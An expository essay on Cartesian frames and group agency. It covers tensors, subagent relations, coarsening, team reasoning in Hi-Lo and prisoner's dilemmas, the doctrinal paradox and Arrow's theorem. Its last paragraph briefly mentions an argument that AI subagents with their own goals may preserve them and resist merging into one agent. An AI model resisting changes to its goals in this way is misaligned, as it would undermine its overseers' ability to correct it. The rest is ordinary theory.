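Jack's frame and Kate's are the same in every row, so these frames don't determine the pair's frame or even whether the pair controls the party. We can use the definition of a sub-tensor to find which frames for the pair are compatible with the members' frames, but we need more information about the situation to choose between them.

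Because of the restriction on sub-tensors, an agent is a member of a team (a multiplicative subagent) exactly when the team's frame is equivalent to a sub-tensor of the agent's frame and some other frame. The frame of any real team made up of Alice and Bob must therefore be one of the sub-tensors of their two frames, up to duplicates.

For finite frames, the tensor is a cautious estimate of what a team can do. Deleting columns never reduces what an agent can ensure, so a real team with the same members can ensure everything the tensor's team can. If any selection of columns qualifies as a sub-tensor, the full set does too, because putting columns back can't make a member's column disappear. The tensor's team can therefore ensure exactly the properties that every team compatible with the members' frames can ensure. It can't ensure a party because some of those teams can't.

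Sometimes no selection qualifies as a sub-tensor. Suppose Jack's detailed frame includes a column in which a meteor strikes before the vote, but Kate's frame doesn't. Their tensor still has the two environments for Luke's votes, but the meteor never appears in it, because each world in the grid must appear in both matrices. We therefore can't recover Jack's frame from any part of this tensor. Two frames can describe teammates only if the same worlds are possible in both.

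### The same problem for commitments

Spurious environments also appear when we try to rebuild one agent from its possible commitments. Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. If Alice cooperates, she gets 2 when Bob cooperates and 0 when he defects. If she defects, she gets 3 when Bob cooperates and 1 when he defects. We can write one frame for Alice committed to cooperating and another for Alice committed to defecting, each with a single row.

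The operation that combines them is the sum, written ⊕. Its agent can use any option from either frame, and its environment specifies separately what would happen in each case:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns are spurious because Bob can't see Alice's move. They would be correct in a game where he could. A sub-sum can delete columns but must keep enough of them to recover both committed versions of Alice, which here means that all four payoffs must still appear. Seven of the sixteen possible selections of columns meet this condition. One of them keeps only the two columns in which Bob responds to Alice's move and deletes the two that describe the real game.

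### Agents that overlap

Two agents that share a choice can't form a meaningful team, because the team could make that choice in two contradictory ways. For example, the two pairs that include Kate share her choice.

Because of this contradiction, the tensor has no environments. Suppose that C's agent has an option a that ensures some property S, and D's agent has an option b that prevents it. An environment (g, h) for the team would have to satisfy a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a). The world on the left has property S and the world on the right lacks it, so no such environment exists. The tensor's matrix therefore has rows but no columns, which makes the tensor equivalent to ⊤, the frame with one option and no environments.

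Any agent that controls something has this conflict with itself. In the detailed vote, Jack ⊗ Jack has no environments, because one copy of Jack could vote for the party while the other voted against it.

This test can miss an overlap when the worlds contain too little detail. In the coarse vote, Jack controls nothing and his frame is identical to Kate's. Combining his frame with itself therefore gives the same six environments as combining it with hers, even though a team of Jack and himself makes no sense.

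A tensor can also be empty when neither agent can ensure what the other can prevent. Suppose that Alice picks one of three doors, Bob picks heads or tails, and the only worlds are "win" and "lose". In each of Alice's three environments exactly one door wins, and in each of Bob's two environments exactly one side of the coin wins. Neither can ensure or prevent a win. A grid of their joint choices must have exactly one winning door for each of Bob's two choices, which makes two winning cells, but also exactly one winning side for each of Alice's three choices, which makes three. No grid meets both conditions, so the two frames can't describe members of one team.

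### Taking a member out of a team

A related operation takes a team D and one member C and produces a frame, C ⊸ D, for the rest of the team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* calls the operation "lollipop", after its symbol, and compares C ⊸ D to a football team with a "football-player-shaped hole" where C used to be. The options of C ⊸ D are the morphisms from C to D, which represent the ways the player can take part in the team. Each of its environments pairs a choice by the removed player with an environment for the team.

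In the detailed vote, removing Jack from the pair he forms with Kate gives back Kate's frame. There are two morphisms from Jack to the pair, one for each of Kate's votes, and four environments, one for each combination of Jack's and Luke's votes.

With the coarse vote, there are now six morphisms from Jack's frame to the pair's, so the person who fills the gap has six options instead of Kate's two. Two of the six match Kate's. If she votes against the party, both Jack and Luke must vote for it, and if she votes for it, only one of them must. The other four options are to cancel the party, hold it regardless, let Jack decide alone, or let Luke decide alone. The lollipop is the dual of a tensor, C ⊸ D = (C ⊗ D\*)\*, so the tensor's spurious environments become spurious options here.

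A reader of the post thought the operation might represent roles in an organisation, which different people can fill. But the reader struggled to separate a role from the particular frame with the gap in it, and attempts to combine roles seemed to lead to contradictions.

### Giving each agent its own argument

All these difficulties come from starting with separate two-sided frames. We could instead describe the whole situation with one function with an argument for each agent. *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) defines a strategic game form this way, as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to each combination of strategies.

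For the majority vote, let m(j, k, l) be "yes" if at least two of the three votes are for the party, and "no" otherwise. To get the frame for Jack and Kate, we put j and k on the agent's side and l on the environment's side. The two columns are m(j, k, against) and m(j, k, for), which are "both needed" and "either suffices". The outcomes are as coarse as before, but the other four columns never arise because the function specifies how the votes combine. The vote with the coin would need a function with an additional argument for chance.

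Vannucci distinguishes three levels of detail in describing the rules of a game. A coalitional description specifies who can do what, a strategic one adds how they can do it, and an extensive one adds when. We can compute the coalitional description from the strategic one, as with the sets of worlds that Jack and Kate can ensure.

Garrabrant and colleagues define team membership using a function with three arguments. A function with one argument for every agent would make groups easy to compute, but it would require a complete list of the separate choices in advance. For the vote, the list is the choices of Jack, Kate and Luke. For Alice's dinner, we would first have to decide whether she is one player or two, with one choosing the kind of meal and the other choosing the plan for carrying it out. Cartesian frames let us describe Alice and each part of her without deciding which of them are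 the basic players.

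## When two descriptions count as the same agent

A Cartesian frame has no list of players, so we can decide whether two frames describe the same agent only by comparing the frames. Garrabrant defines three relations that could serve as the test, from strictest to loosest: isomorphism, biextensional equivalence and being subagents of each other.

### From isomorphism to mutual subagents

Two frames are isomorphic, written C ≅ D, if a morphism between them pairs off their agent options one to one and does the same for their environment options. Their matrices then have the same worlds in corresponding cells and differ only in the names and order of the rows and columns. If we swap "Jack" and "Kate" everywhere in Jack's detailed voting frame, we get Kate's, but the two frames aren't isomorphic, because the swap also turns world J into world K.

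Isomorphism depends on how finely someone happens to list the options. Suppose two people describe the person who may carry an umbrella. One of them lists a red and a blue umbrella, and distinguishes hazy from clear sunshine:

| | rain | hazy sun | clear sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red umbrella** | ur | us | us |
| **blue umbrella** | ur | us | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | ns |

The other lists one umbrella but two places to leave it, and distinguishes drizzle from heavy rain:

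| | drizzle | heavy rain | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | ur | us |
| **left in the hall** | nr | nr | ns |
| **left in the car** | nr | nr | ns |

Both matrices have three rows and three columns, but they aren't isomorphic, because the entry "us" appears four times in the upper one and once in the lower one. Deleting duplicate rows and columns turns both into the original two-by-two frame, so the two are biextensionally equivalent. Garrabrant gives the same pair of matrices without the umbrella example. He values biextensional equivalence because it puts less weight on the lists of options and more on the worlds that result.

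C and D are mutual subagents, written C ⋈ D, if C ◃ D and D ◃ C. Equivalent frames always meet this condition. Garrabrant considers ⋈ less natural and less important than the other two relations, and discusses it mainly to show that mutual subagents need not be equivalent.

We can state all three relations in terms of morphisms, along with the still looser relation in which each agent is at least as strong as the other:

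| relation | what the morphisms between C and D must do |
|---|---|
| **isomorphic (≅)** | going from one frame to the other and back returns every option to itself |
| **equivalent (≃)** | going there and back returns every option to itself or to a duplicate |
| **mutual subagents (⋈)** | the morphisms from C to D together reach every environment option of C, and those from D to C reach every environment option of D |
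| **each at least as strong** | at least one morphism goes in each direction |

If C and D are mutual subagents (C ⋈ D) and both frames have at least one environment option, then there are morphisms in both directions, so the two agents can ensure and prevent exactly the same properties. The same worlds also appear in both matrices. Morphisms in both directions don't guarantee that the worlds match. For example, there are morphisms both ways between the frame that contains w₀ and w₁ and the single-cell frame that contains only w₀, but these frames aren't mutual subagents.

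Having the same powers is an even weaker condition. Player 1 can force the same sets of outcomes in both of Pauly's games, but there is no morphism from the frame with four rows to the frame with two. Such a morphism would have to match each of player 2's offers with itself, because b and c never appear in the same column. It would then have to send the row "a, c" to an identical row, which the smaller frame doesn't have.

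### Two people with the same frame

Under majority rule, Jack and Kate have identical matrices when the worlds record only whether there is a party, so they count as the same agent by even the strictest criterion on the list.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds. Jack and Kate have the same perspective on the party. Their frame describes a pattern of options, which any number of people can share. One person can also have several inequivalent frames, as Yosef does before and after he picks his first digit.

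Jack's and Kate's frames differ only if the worlds distinguish Jack's vote from Kate's. If the worlds record Luke's vote and how many of the other two voted for the party, J merges with K and JL with KL. This leaves six of the original eight worlds, but Jack's and Kate's frames are still identical. Four worlds are enough if they record whether there is a party and whether Jack voted for it, because Jack can ensure that he voted for it and Kate can't ensure that he did.

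The missing detail may also concern what happens inside an agent. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, someone gives an AI a number and asks whether it is prime. The AI heats up if it works out the answer, and it can also heat up by wasting energy. Each world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the AI is hot:

| | number is prime | number is not prime |
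|---|---|---|
| **work it out, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **work it out, answer wrongly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

In this frame, the AI does not observe whether the number is prime. It would need an option that acts like the third row for primes and like the fourth row for other numbers, so that it is always right and stays cool. If we leave out the temperature, the last two rows become duplicates of the two above them. The remaining four rows cover every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI now observes whether the number is prime. Its frame is then the same as that of a second AI that is given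 the answer and never heats up.

Once a coarsening has merged two agents, their coarse frames can't be used to tell them apart. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives a standard way to turn a coarse frame into a detailed one, by letting the environment choose a detailed world for each coarse world. In the vote, four detailed worlds have a party and four don't, so the environment has 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose, and each column of Jack's coarse frame becomes sixteen columns. Coarsening the result gives back the original frame, up to duplicates. But Jack and Kate get the same detailed frame, and it is wrong for both. In the row "Jack for", the environment can choose KL, a world in which Jack voted against the party.

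In the most extreme coarsening, all outcomes count as a single world. Every cell of a matrix then contains that world, so all its rows are identical, and so are all its columns. Every frame with at least one option on each side therefore collapses to one cell, which makes Jack, the trio and the coalition with no members equivalent. Jack's two-by-four matrix is still not isomorphic to the trio's eight-by-one matrix, but they differ only in their numbers of options, none of which affects the outcome.

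### The leader who can delegate

Garrabrant's example of mutual subagents is a team, Alice and Bob, that chooses between cake and pie. Alice is the leader. She can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide, and the worlds record only the dessert. This is her frame:

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **choose cake** | cake | cake |
| **choose pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

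The team's frame has a single environment, because nobody outside the team affects the dessert:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **cake** | cake |
| **pie** | pie |

Alice is a member of the team. One morphism from her frame to the team's fixes Bob's pick as cake and sends her option "let Bob decide" to the team's option "cake". Another fixes his pick as pie and sends "let Bob decide" to "pie". Together, the two morphisms reach both of Alice's columns and both of the team's rows, so she is a multiplicative subagent of the team.

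Now suppose Alice commits to not delegating. Deleting the bottom row of her matrix leaves "cake, cake" and "pie, pie". The two columns are then identical, and deleting one of them gives the team's frame. The team is therefore equivalent to the committed Alice, who is an additive subagent of the original Alice:

team ◃+ Alice ◃× team.

Alice and the team are subagents of each other but aren't equivalent, because "let Bob decide" doesn't duplicate either of Alice's other options.

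If mutual subagents counted as the same agent, Alice would be the same agent as the whole team. Bob is a subagent of the team, but the team isn't a subagent of Bob, because he can't ensure either dessert. Since the team is a subagent of Alice, Bob is also a subagent of Alice, even though he is her entire environment. He counts as her subagent because of a game in which she chooses whichever dessert he picks, although nobody plays this game in the story.

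In the coarse vote, the pair (Jack and Kate) and the trio have the same two matrices, with Luke in Bob's place, so they are mutual subagents too. Any two agents with the same possible worlds are mutual subagents if each can ensure every one of those worlds.

Describing the worlds in more detail distinguishes Alice from her team. Suppose Bob writes down his pick in advance, and each world includes both his pick and Alice's choice. The team can now ensure any one of the six possible worlds, but Alice can't ensure any single one, so the team is no longer a subagent of Alice, though she is still a member of the team.

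### Whether the two kinds of subagent cause the problem

Alice is a subagent of the team through membership, and the team is a subagent of Alice through commitment. The problem may be that the general definition combines these two relations. Separating them does solve it for commitments between finite frames. If C ◃+ D, then C has at most as many distinct rows as D. If D ◃+ C as well, they have the same number of distinct rows, so neither commitment removed any and the frames are equivalent.

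But membership has the problem on its own. Suppose that in another version of the example Alice can delegate to Bob or to Carol:

| | both pick cake | Bob cake, Carol pie | Bob pie, Carol cake | both pick pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **choose cake** | cake | cake | cake | cake |
| **choose pie** | pie | pie | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | cake | pie | pie |
| **let Carol decide** | cake | pie | cake | pie |

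This frame and Alice's original one are multiplicative subagents of each other. One morphism from the smaller frame to the larger sends "let Bob decide" to itself, and another sends it to "let Carol decide". Together they reach both columns of the smaller frame and all four rows of the larger.

In the other direction, there is a morphism for each column of the larger frame. Each morphism sends the smaller frame's "Bob picks cake" to "both pick cake" and "Bob picks pie" to that column. It sends each option to delegate to "let Bob decide" if that delegate picks pie in that column, and to "choose cake" otherwise. Together, these four morphisms reach all four columns of the larger frame and all three rows of the smaller. The two frames aren't equivalent because they have different numbers of distinct rows.

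### Mixed strategies

Delegating to Bob resembles a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses between options at random. Garrabrant compares Bob to a random bit that the environment can't see, and informally conjectures that two finite frames are mutual subagents if and only if we can get from one to the other by something like adding and removing mixed strategies for the agent.

One direction is easy to check if adding a mixed strategy means adding a coin to the environment and a row that follows it. Suppose the person with the umbrella can also let a coin decide, and takes the umbrella on heads:

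| | rain, heads | rain, tails | sun, heads | sun, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | nr | ns | ns |
| **toss the coin** | ur | nr | us | ns |

If she commits to not using the coin, we get her original frame up to duplicates. In the other direction, one morphism fixes the coin as heads, so tossing it amounts to taking the umbrella, and another fixes it as tails, so tossing it amounts to leaving the umbrella at home. Together, the two morphisms reach all four columns, so the frames are mutual subagents. The same argument works for a mixture of any two options in any frame. The harder part of the conjecture is that finite frames have no other kind of mutual subagents.

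The coin has to be independent of the weather. If it landed heads exactly when it rained, only the columns "rain, heads" and "sun, tails" would remain, and the bottom row would mean "umbrella only if it rains". She could then ensure that her umbrella matches the weather, which she can't do in the original frame, so the two frames would not be mutual subagents.

For infinite frames, Garrabrant gives a counterexample, which we can describe as a game with boxes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent hides a red or a blue ball in one box, and the environment opens one box or none. The matrix begins like this:

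| | open none | open box 1 | open box 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red in box 1** | nothing | red | nothing | … |
| **blue in box 1** | nothing | blue | nothing | … |
| **red in box 2** | nothing | nothing | red | … |
| **blue in box 2** | nothing | nothing | blue | … |
| **…** | … | … | … | … |

Suppose the agent commits to not putting a red ball in box 1. The new frame isn't equivalent to the old one, because its column for box 1 contains blue but no red, and the old frame has no such column. If the agent also rules out a blue ball in box 1, opening that box has the same result as opening none. The remaining boxes form a copy of the original game, with box 2 in place of box 1.

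The worlds are "red", "blue" and "nothing" regardless of the box, so this copy is equivalent to the original frame. Each of the two frames is therefore an additive subagent of the other. Neither commitment removed an option that was a mixture of the remaining ones. For example, only the first row produces a red ball when the environment opens box 1. The counting argument for finite frames fails here because an infinite list can lose rows and still be as long as before.

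### Which relations survive a change of detail

Coarsening never destroys a subagent relation, and the currying definition shows that it also preserves the kind of relation. In the notation of *cartesian frames definitions*, a list of the definitions in Garrabrant's sequence, p°(D) is the frame D coarsened by the map p. The coarsened frame has the same agent options as D, so any game Z whose outcomes are options of D's agent still works for p°(D), and

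p°(D°(Z)) = (p°(D))°(Z),

because the cell for y, x and f contains p((y ⋄ x) ⋆ f) on both sides.

If C ≃ D°(Z), then p°(C) ≃ (p°(D))°(Z), so the same game Z works before and after coarsening. A committed agent remains an additive subagent because Z still has a single environment option. A team member remains a multiplicative subagent because every option of the larger agent still appears in Z. Mutual subagents also remain mutual subagents. These results apply to frames that already describe the agents correctly. The tensor of two coarse frames may still differ from the real team's coarse frame.

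Differences between agents may disappear, as the vote shows:

| | every vote recorded | only the result recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack is a subagent of the pair Jack and Kate** | yes | yes |
| **Jack is a subagent of the pair Kate and Luke** | no | yes |
| **the trio is a subagent of the pair Jack and Kate** | no | yes |
| **the trio is a subagent of Jack** | no | no |
| **Jack's frame is equivalent to Kate's** | no | yes |

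Coarsening a description of the world preserves the subagent relation, so if one agent isn't a subagent of another in a coarse description, it can't be one in any more detailed description of the same two agents. For example, the trio can ensure a party and Jack can't, so no further detail about the vote could make the trio a subagent of Jack.

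## What a group needs in order to act as one agent

The frame for a team includes every combination of its members' choices as an option, and the theory assumes that an agent can choose freely among its options. The members of a real team may have no way to make that choice together. Suppose that two players sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each presses a button marked "high" or a button marked "low". They get 2 each if both press "high", 1 each if both press "low", and nothing if they press different buttons. Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. If the possible worlds record only what each player gets, both players have this frame:

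| | other presses high | other presses low |
|---|---|---|
| **press high** | 2 | 0 |
| **press low** | 0 | 1 |

The pair's frame has one environment:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **both press high** | 2 |
| **only the first presses high** | 0 |
| **only the second presses high** | 0 |
| **both press low** | 1 |

The pair can ensure a 2. Neither player can do so alone, although either can prevent it by pressing "low".

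The tensor gives exactly this frame for the pair. Every row and every column of a grid of their joint choices must be either "2, 0" or "0, 1", and only the real game meets this condition, so there is no spurious environment like the one in the game with two buttons that destroy the Earth. But the pair's frame would be the same if one person sat in front of both sets of buttons. That person could press "high" twice, whereas the two players have to reach the top row by choosing separately.

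### Why rational players can get stuck

Each player should press whichever button, "high" or "low", they expect the other to press. But what each should expect depends on what the other expects, so the reasoning is circular. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, argue that two perfectly rational players can't reach "high" by valid reasoning, even if each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

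Real players find the game easy. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) cites an experiment in which 56 students faced two versions of the game. "High" paid ten times as much as "low" in one version and only a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 students chose "high". The puzzle is therefore to explain why this choice is rational.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject several explanations. One is that a player who knows nothing about the other should assume the other is equally likely to press either button. Pressing "high" then has an expected payoff of 1, and pressing "low" has ½. But the other player can reason the same way and will then certainly press "high", which contradicts the assumption.

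Caring about the other player doesn't help either. Suppose a player gives weight λ to their own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff x, so the weighted total is λx + (1 − λ)x = x, and the matrix stays the same.

Even talking beforehand may not be enough for a group to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they both hunt a stag and 7 each if they both hunt a hare. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Gold and Colman recount an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that a promise to hunt the stag gives the other hunter no information, because each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever they plan to do themselves.

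### Asking what "we" should do

The economist Michael Bacharach proposed a different kind of reasoning, which *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) presents as part of a revision of game theory. In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" and then does their own part of the answer. Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument that a member of a group S can use. Its premises, besides membership itself, are that the following facts are common knowledge in the group:

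- Every member identifies with S, meaning that they think of it as a single unit with a single objective.
- Every member wants to maximise the same payoff function U.
- One combination of actions, A, gives a higher value of U than any other.

The member concludes that they should do their part of A. In Hi-Lo, the member compares the four rows of the pair's frame, finds that "both press high" is best, and presses "high". If S has only one member, this is ordinary individual reasoning.

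The argument works only if one row is better than all the others. If both players pressing "low" also had a payoff of 2, team reasoning would rule out the two middle rows but would not help the players choose between the other two.

Gold and Sugden use a prisoner's dilemma to show why sharing a goal is not enough. Two players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 10. Suppose both now care only about the average of their payoffs:

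| | other cooperates | other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 8 | 5 |
| **defect** | 5 | 6 |

A player who expects the other to defect should still defect, because 6 is more than 5. The new goal has turned the dilemma into a variant of Hi-Lo, in which each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. To escape this circularity, the players have to change who they think is choosing, as well as what they want.

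They may also be unsure whether the other player has made that change. In Bacharach's theory, identifying with a group is a psychological matter, and each player does so with some probability ω. A player who doesn't identify with the pair defects. The pair can therefore only adopt a plan, which each player follows if they identify with it. We can write the plans as a Cartesian frame whose worlds are average payoffs:

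| | both identify | only the first identifies | only the second identifies | neither identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **plan: both cooperate** | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **plan: only the first cooperates** | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **plan: only the second cooperates** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| **plan: both defect** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

This pair can ensure a 6 but not an 8. If the players identify with the pair independently of each other, the expected payoff of the top plan is

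8ω² + 2 × 5ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²,

which is more than 6 only if ω is greater than ½. The frame can show that cooperation depends on what the players think of themselves as, but choosing a plan also requires a value for ω.

In Robert Sugden's version of the theory, a person needs more assurance than in Bacharach's before reasoning as a team member. Gold and Colman explain the difference with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5, while two defectors get 1 each. If the team's payoff is the sum, Bacharach's team member will cooperate even when the other player is certain to defect, because the team then gets 5 instead of 2. Sugden's theory doesn't require anyone to make that sacrifice.

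People can also coordinate without team reasoning. *Testing team reasoning* describes a laboratory experiment in which 46.4% of people paired with strangers used a team-reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6% of those paired with friends. Strangers who used team reasoning tended to identify more strongly with their partner. Friends showed no such link, and their choices followed what they expected their partner to do. Friends may have known each other well enough to predict the other's choice.

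### Whether an individual has a reason to join

The main objection is that team reasoning specifies what members should do without giving anyone a reason to be a member. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that individuals do have a reason, because a group can bring about results they prefer to anything they could achieve alone. *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) replies that individuals will often do better by reasoning for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, someone who expects the other player to cooperate gets 10 by defecting and 8 by cooperating.

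The paper also argues that the conditions that make team reasoning rational make it unnecessary to join the team. In Hi-Lo, a team member presses "high" knowing that the other player will do the same, but anyone who knows this already has an individual reason to press "high". This is a good argument about a player who has that knowledge, but it doesn't explain how two players could get it if each is waiting to find out what the other will do. Team reasoning at least offers an explanation, since each player knows how the other reasons. The argument is also harder to apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where knowing that the other player will cooperate gives an individual no selfish reason to cooperate.

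Gold and Colman defend team reasoning, but they concede that there are "probably insuperable" problems with showing that it is rational to identify with a group. To judge whether joining is worthwhile, we need a goal, and that goal has to belong to either the individual or the group. We therefore have to assume which of them is the agent before we can make the judgement.

They don't think this automatically favours the individual. When a person makes a series of choices, game theorists can treat the person at each moment as a separate player, and these momentary selves can fail to coordinate just as two people can. Yosef, who picks the first and third digits of a number, is such a team. Most people still think the goals of the whole person matter more than those of the person at one moment, even though each choice happens at a particular moment.

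### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them

A group can produce an outcome without acting as one agent. Gold and Sugden contrast two people who plan a trip to Edinburgh with two who happen to meet on the train there. In a frame whose worlds differ only in who goes to Edinburgh, both cases lead to the same world. For Gold and Sugden, the difference is the reasoning that led to the trip. Two strangers pushing a car together can therefore, if they reason about what "we" should do, count as a group agent while they push.

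In *Group agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit consider more lasting groups, such as companies, governments and universities, and argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they start from a general account of agency with three conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must have states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, have states that motivate it, such as desires or preferences, and be able to process both kinds of state and act on them.

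A Cartesian frame contains neither beliefs nor desires. The nearest thing to a belief is observation. The frame of the person who sees the weather before she leaves shows that she could respond to rain, but not whether she believes it is raining or wants to stay dry. The theory assumes the third condition when it treats the rows of a matrix as things an agent can choose.

### Three judges and an inconsistent verdict

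Even if every member meets the three conditions, the group may not. Suppose that three judges have to decide whether someone broke a contract. Let p be the claim that the contract forbade a certain act, and q the claim that the defendant did it. The defendant is liable exactly when both are true. The judges vote on all three questions, and the majority decides each one:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
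| **first judge** | yes | yes | yes |
| **second judge** | yes | no | no |
| **third judge** | no | yes | no |
| **majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the court accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The court can't base its decision on all three judgments, because the first two require it to find the defendant liable and the third requires it not to. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

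We can write a frame for the court in which each world is a set of three majority answers. A consistent judge can vote in four ways, since their answers on p and q determine the third, so the court has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options and a single environment. These options lead to five worlds. Four are the consistent verdicts, and the fifth is "yes, yes, no", which results from the six ways to assign the three sets of votes in the table to the judges. After we delete duplicate rows, the frame has five rows with one world in each.

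These rows show which verdicts can result, but the frame doesn't mark any of them as inconsistent. A frame for a court choosing between five unrelated options would have the same form. To identify the inconsistent verdict, we have to know what "and" means and pick out the set of consistent verdicts ourselves. We can then use the frame to see who has power over that set. The court controls whether its verdict is consistent. A single judge can ensure that it is, whatever the evidence in the case, by voting "no" on everything. A majority for both p and q would then require both of the other judges to accept both claims, and they would also form a majority for "p and q".

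Other methods besides majority voting have this problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves a general impossibility theorem. Suppose a procedure accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, gives all members equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule, based only on the members' answers to that question. For linked questions like the judges', no such procedure always gives the group complete and consistent judgments.

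The court could avoid this problem by giving up the last requirement, voting only on p and q and inferring the third answer from the results. In the case above, it would find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. The reformed court's frame lacks the row "yes, yes, no", so this court is an additive subagent of the old one, as if the old court had committed to being consistent.

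It is less clear who makes this commitment. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason at the level of the group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how a group could take that step unless it were already an agent. The formal definition of a commitment does not settle the question, because it compares the two frames without specifying how the row was removed. Each judge might have accepted the new rule separately, or a legislature might have imposed it. Pettit (2023) includes the acquiescence of individual members among the five elements of group agency. The other four are flexibility in pursuing purposes, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

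### One standard of rationality for members and groups

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that Cartesian frames could help explain how individual and group rationality are related. They discuss the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals may form irrational groups and irrational individuals may form rational ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks supported the thesis in 2011 by showing that learning strategies that succeed for an individual alone can fail in a group. In their approach, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no acts of its own. In a Cartesian frame, the group is an agent with options, so Garrabrant and colleagues propose judging it by the standards used for individuals, such as whether it maximises expected utility.

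A simpler standard is enough to try this out on the prisoner's dilemma. Let us call an agent irrational if it chooses an option when another would do better in every environment. If each world records both players' payoffs, we can coarsen the first player's frame so that it shows only their own payoff:

| | second player cooperates | second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 8 | 0 |
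| **defect** | 10 | 6 |

Defecting is better for the first player in both columns, and it is likewise always better for the second player. We can coarsen the pair's frame to show the average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise. If both defect, each player is therefore rational but the pair is not, and if both cooperate, the reverse is true. This supports both halves of the independence thesis, with the same test of rationality applied to the players and the pair.

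However, using the average payoff was our choice, because the frames specify the pair's options but not its preferences. If we had coarsened the pair's frame to the first player's payoff instead, the pair's best option would have been for only the second player to cooperate, which gives the first player 10.

This limits how far the approach can avoid the problem that Kenneth Arrow raised. Suppose that Jack, Kate and Luke are choosing where to hold their party:

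| | first choice | second choice | third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | beach | hall | park |
| **Kate** | hall | park | beach |
| **Luke** | park | beach | hall |

Majorities prefer the beach to the hall, the hall to the park and the park to the beach, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem generalises this example. With at least three alternatives, no rule for combining individual rankings always gives a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two alternatives only by how members rank those two, and avoiding a dictator. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit compare Arrow's theorem with their own and note that his doesn't apply straightforwardly to cases like the three judges', where the group decides several linked propositions.

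Garrabrant and colleagues say their approach differs from Arrow's in starting from actions instead of preferences and in letting a group have options that its members lack, as in the vote. In the frame for the choice of venue, the trio can ensure any of the three places, and no cycle appears because the frame contains no preferences. But to judge whether the beach is a rational choice for the trio, we have to specify what the trio prefers. If we have only the three rankings, we face Arrow's problem again. Averaging numerical payoffs avoids that problem only by assuming that we can compare one person's gain with another's.

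The standard that Garrabrant and colleagues suggest also requires probabilities, which they have not yet added to the theory, so it is a proposal for an extended version. That extension would also have to connect the probabilities in different frames, because Kate's vote needs a probability in Jack's frame but is part of what the agent chooses in the frame for Jack and Kate.

Cartesian frames are better suited to some related questions, such as how sensitive a group is to members who don't share its aims. We can move an unreliable member's choice into the environment and see what the rest of the group can still ensure. In the vote on the party, any two of the friends control the result, so the others still control it if one member is unreliable. In Hi-Lo, if one player is unreliable, the other can't ensure even a payoff of 1.

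### Groups whose parts have goals of their own

*Hierarchical Agency*, a post about AI alignment, calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents. The theory must be able to describe real situations, and it must treat wholes and parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails the second requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Cartesian frames meet it, since Jack and the trio are both represented by frames. But the post also requires the objects to represent intentions, which frames don't do.

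Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, began to sketch a theory that starts from goals, which he calls coalitional agency. In this theory, an agent consists of cooperating subagents with their own goals, and the theory must also explain conflict between those goals. *Coalitional agency*, which concerns the goals of AI systems, draws on Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals will usually have reason to preserve them. If that applies to subagents too, they may resist merging into a single agent with a single goal.

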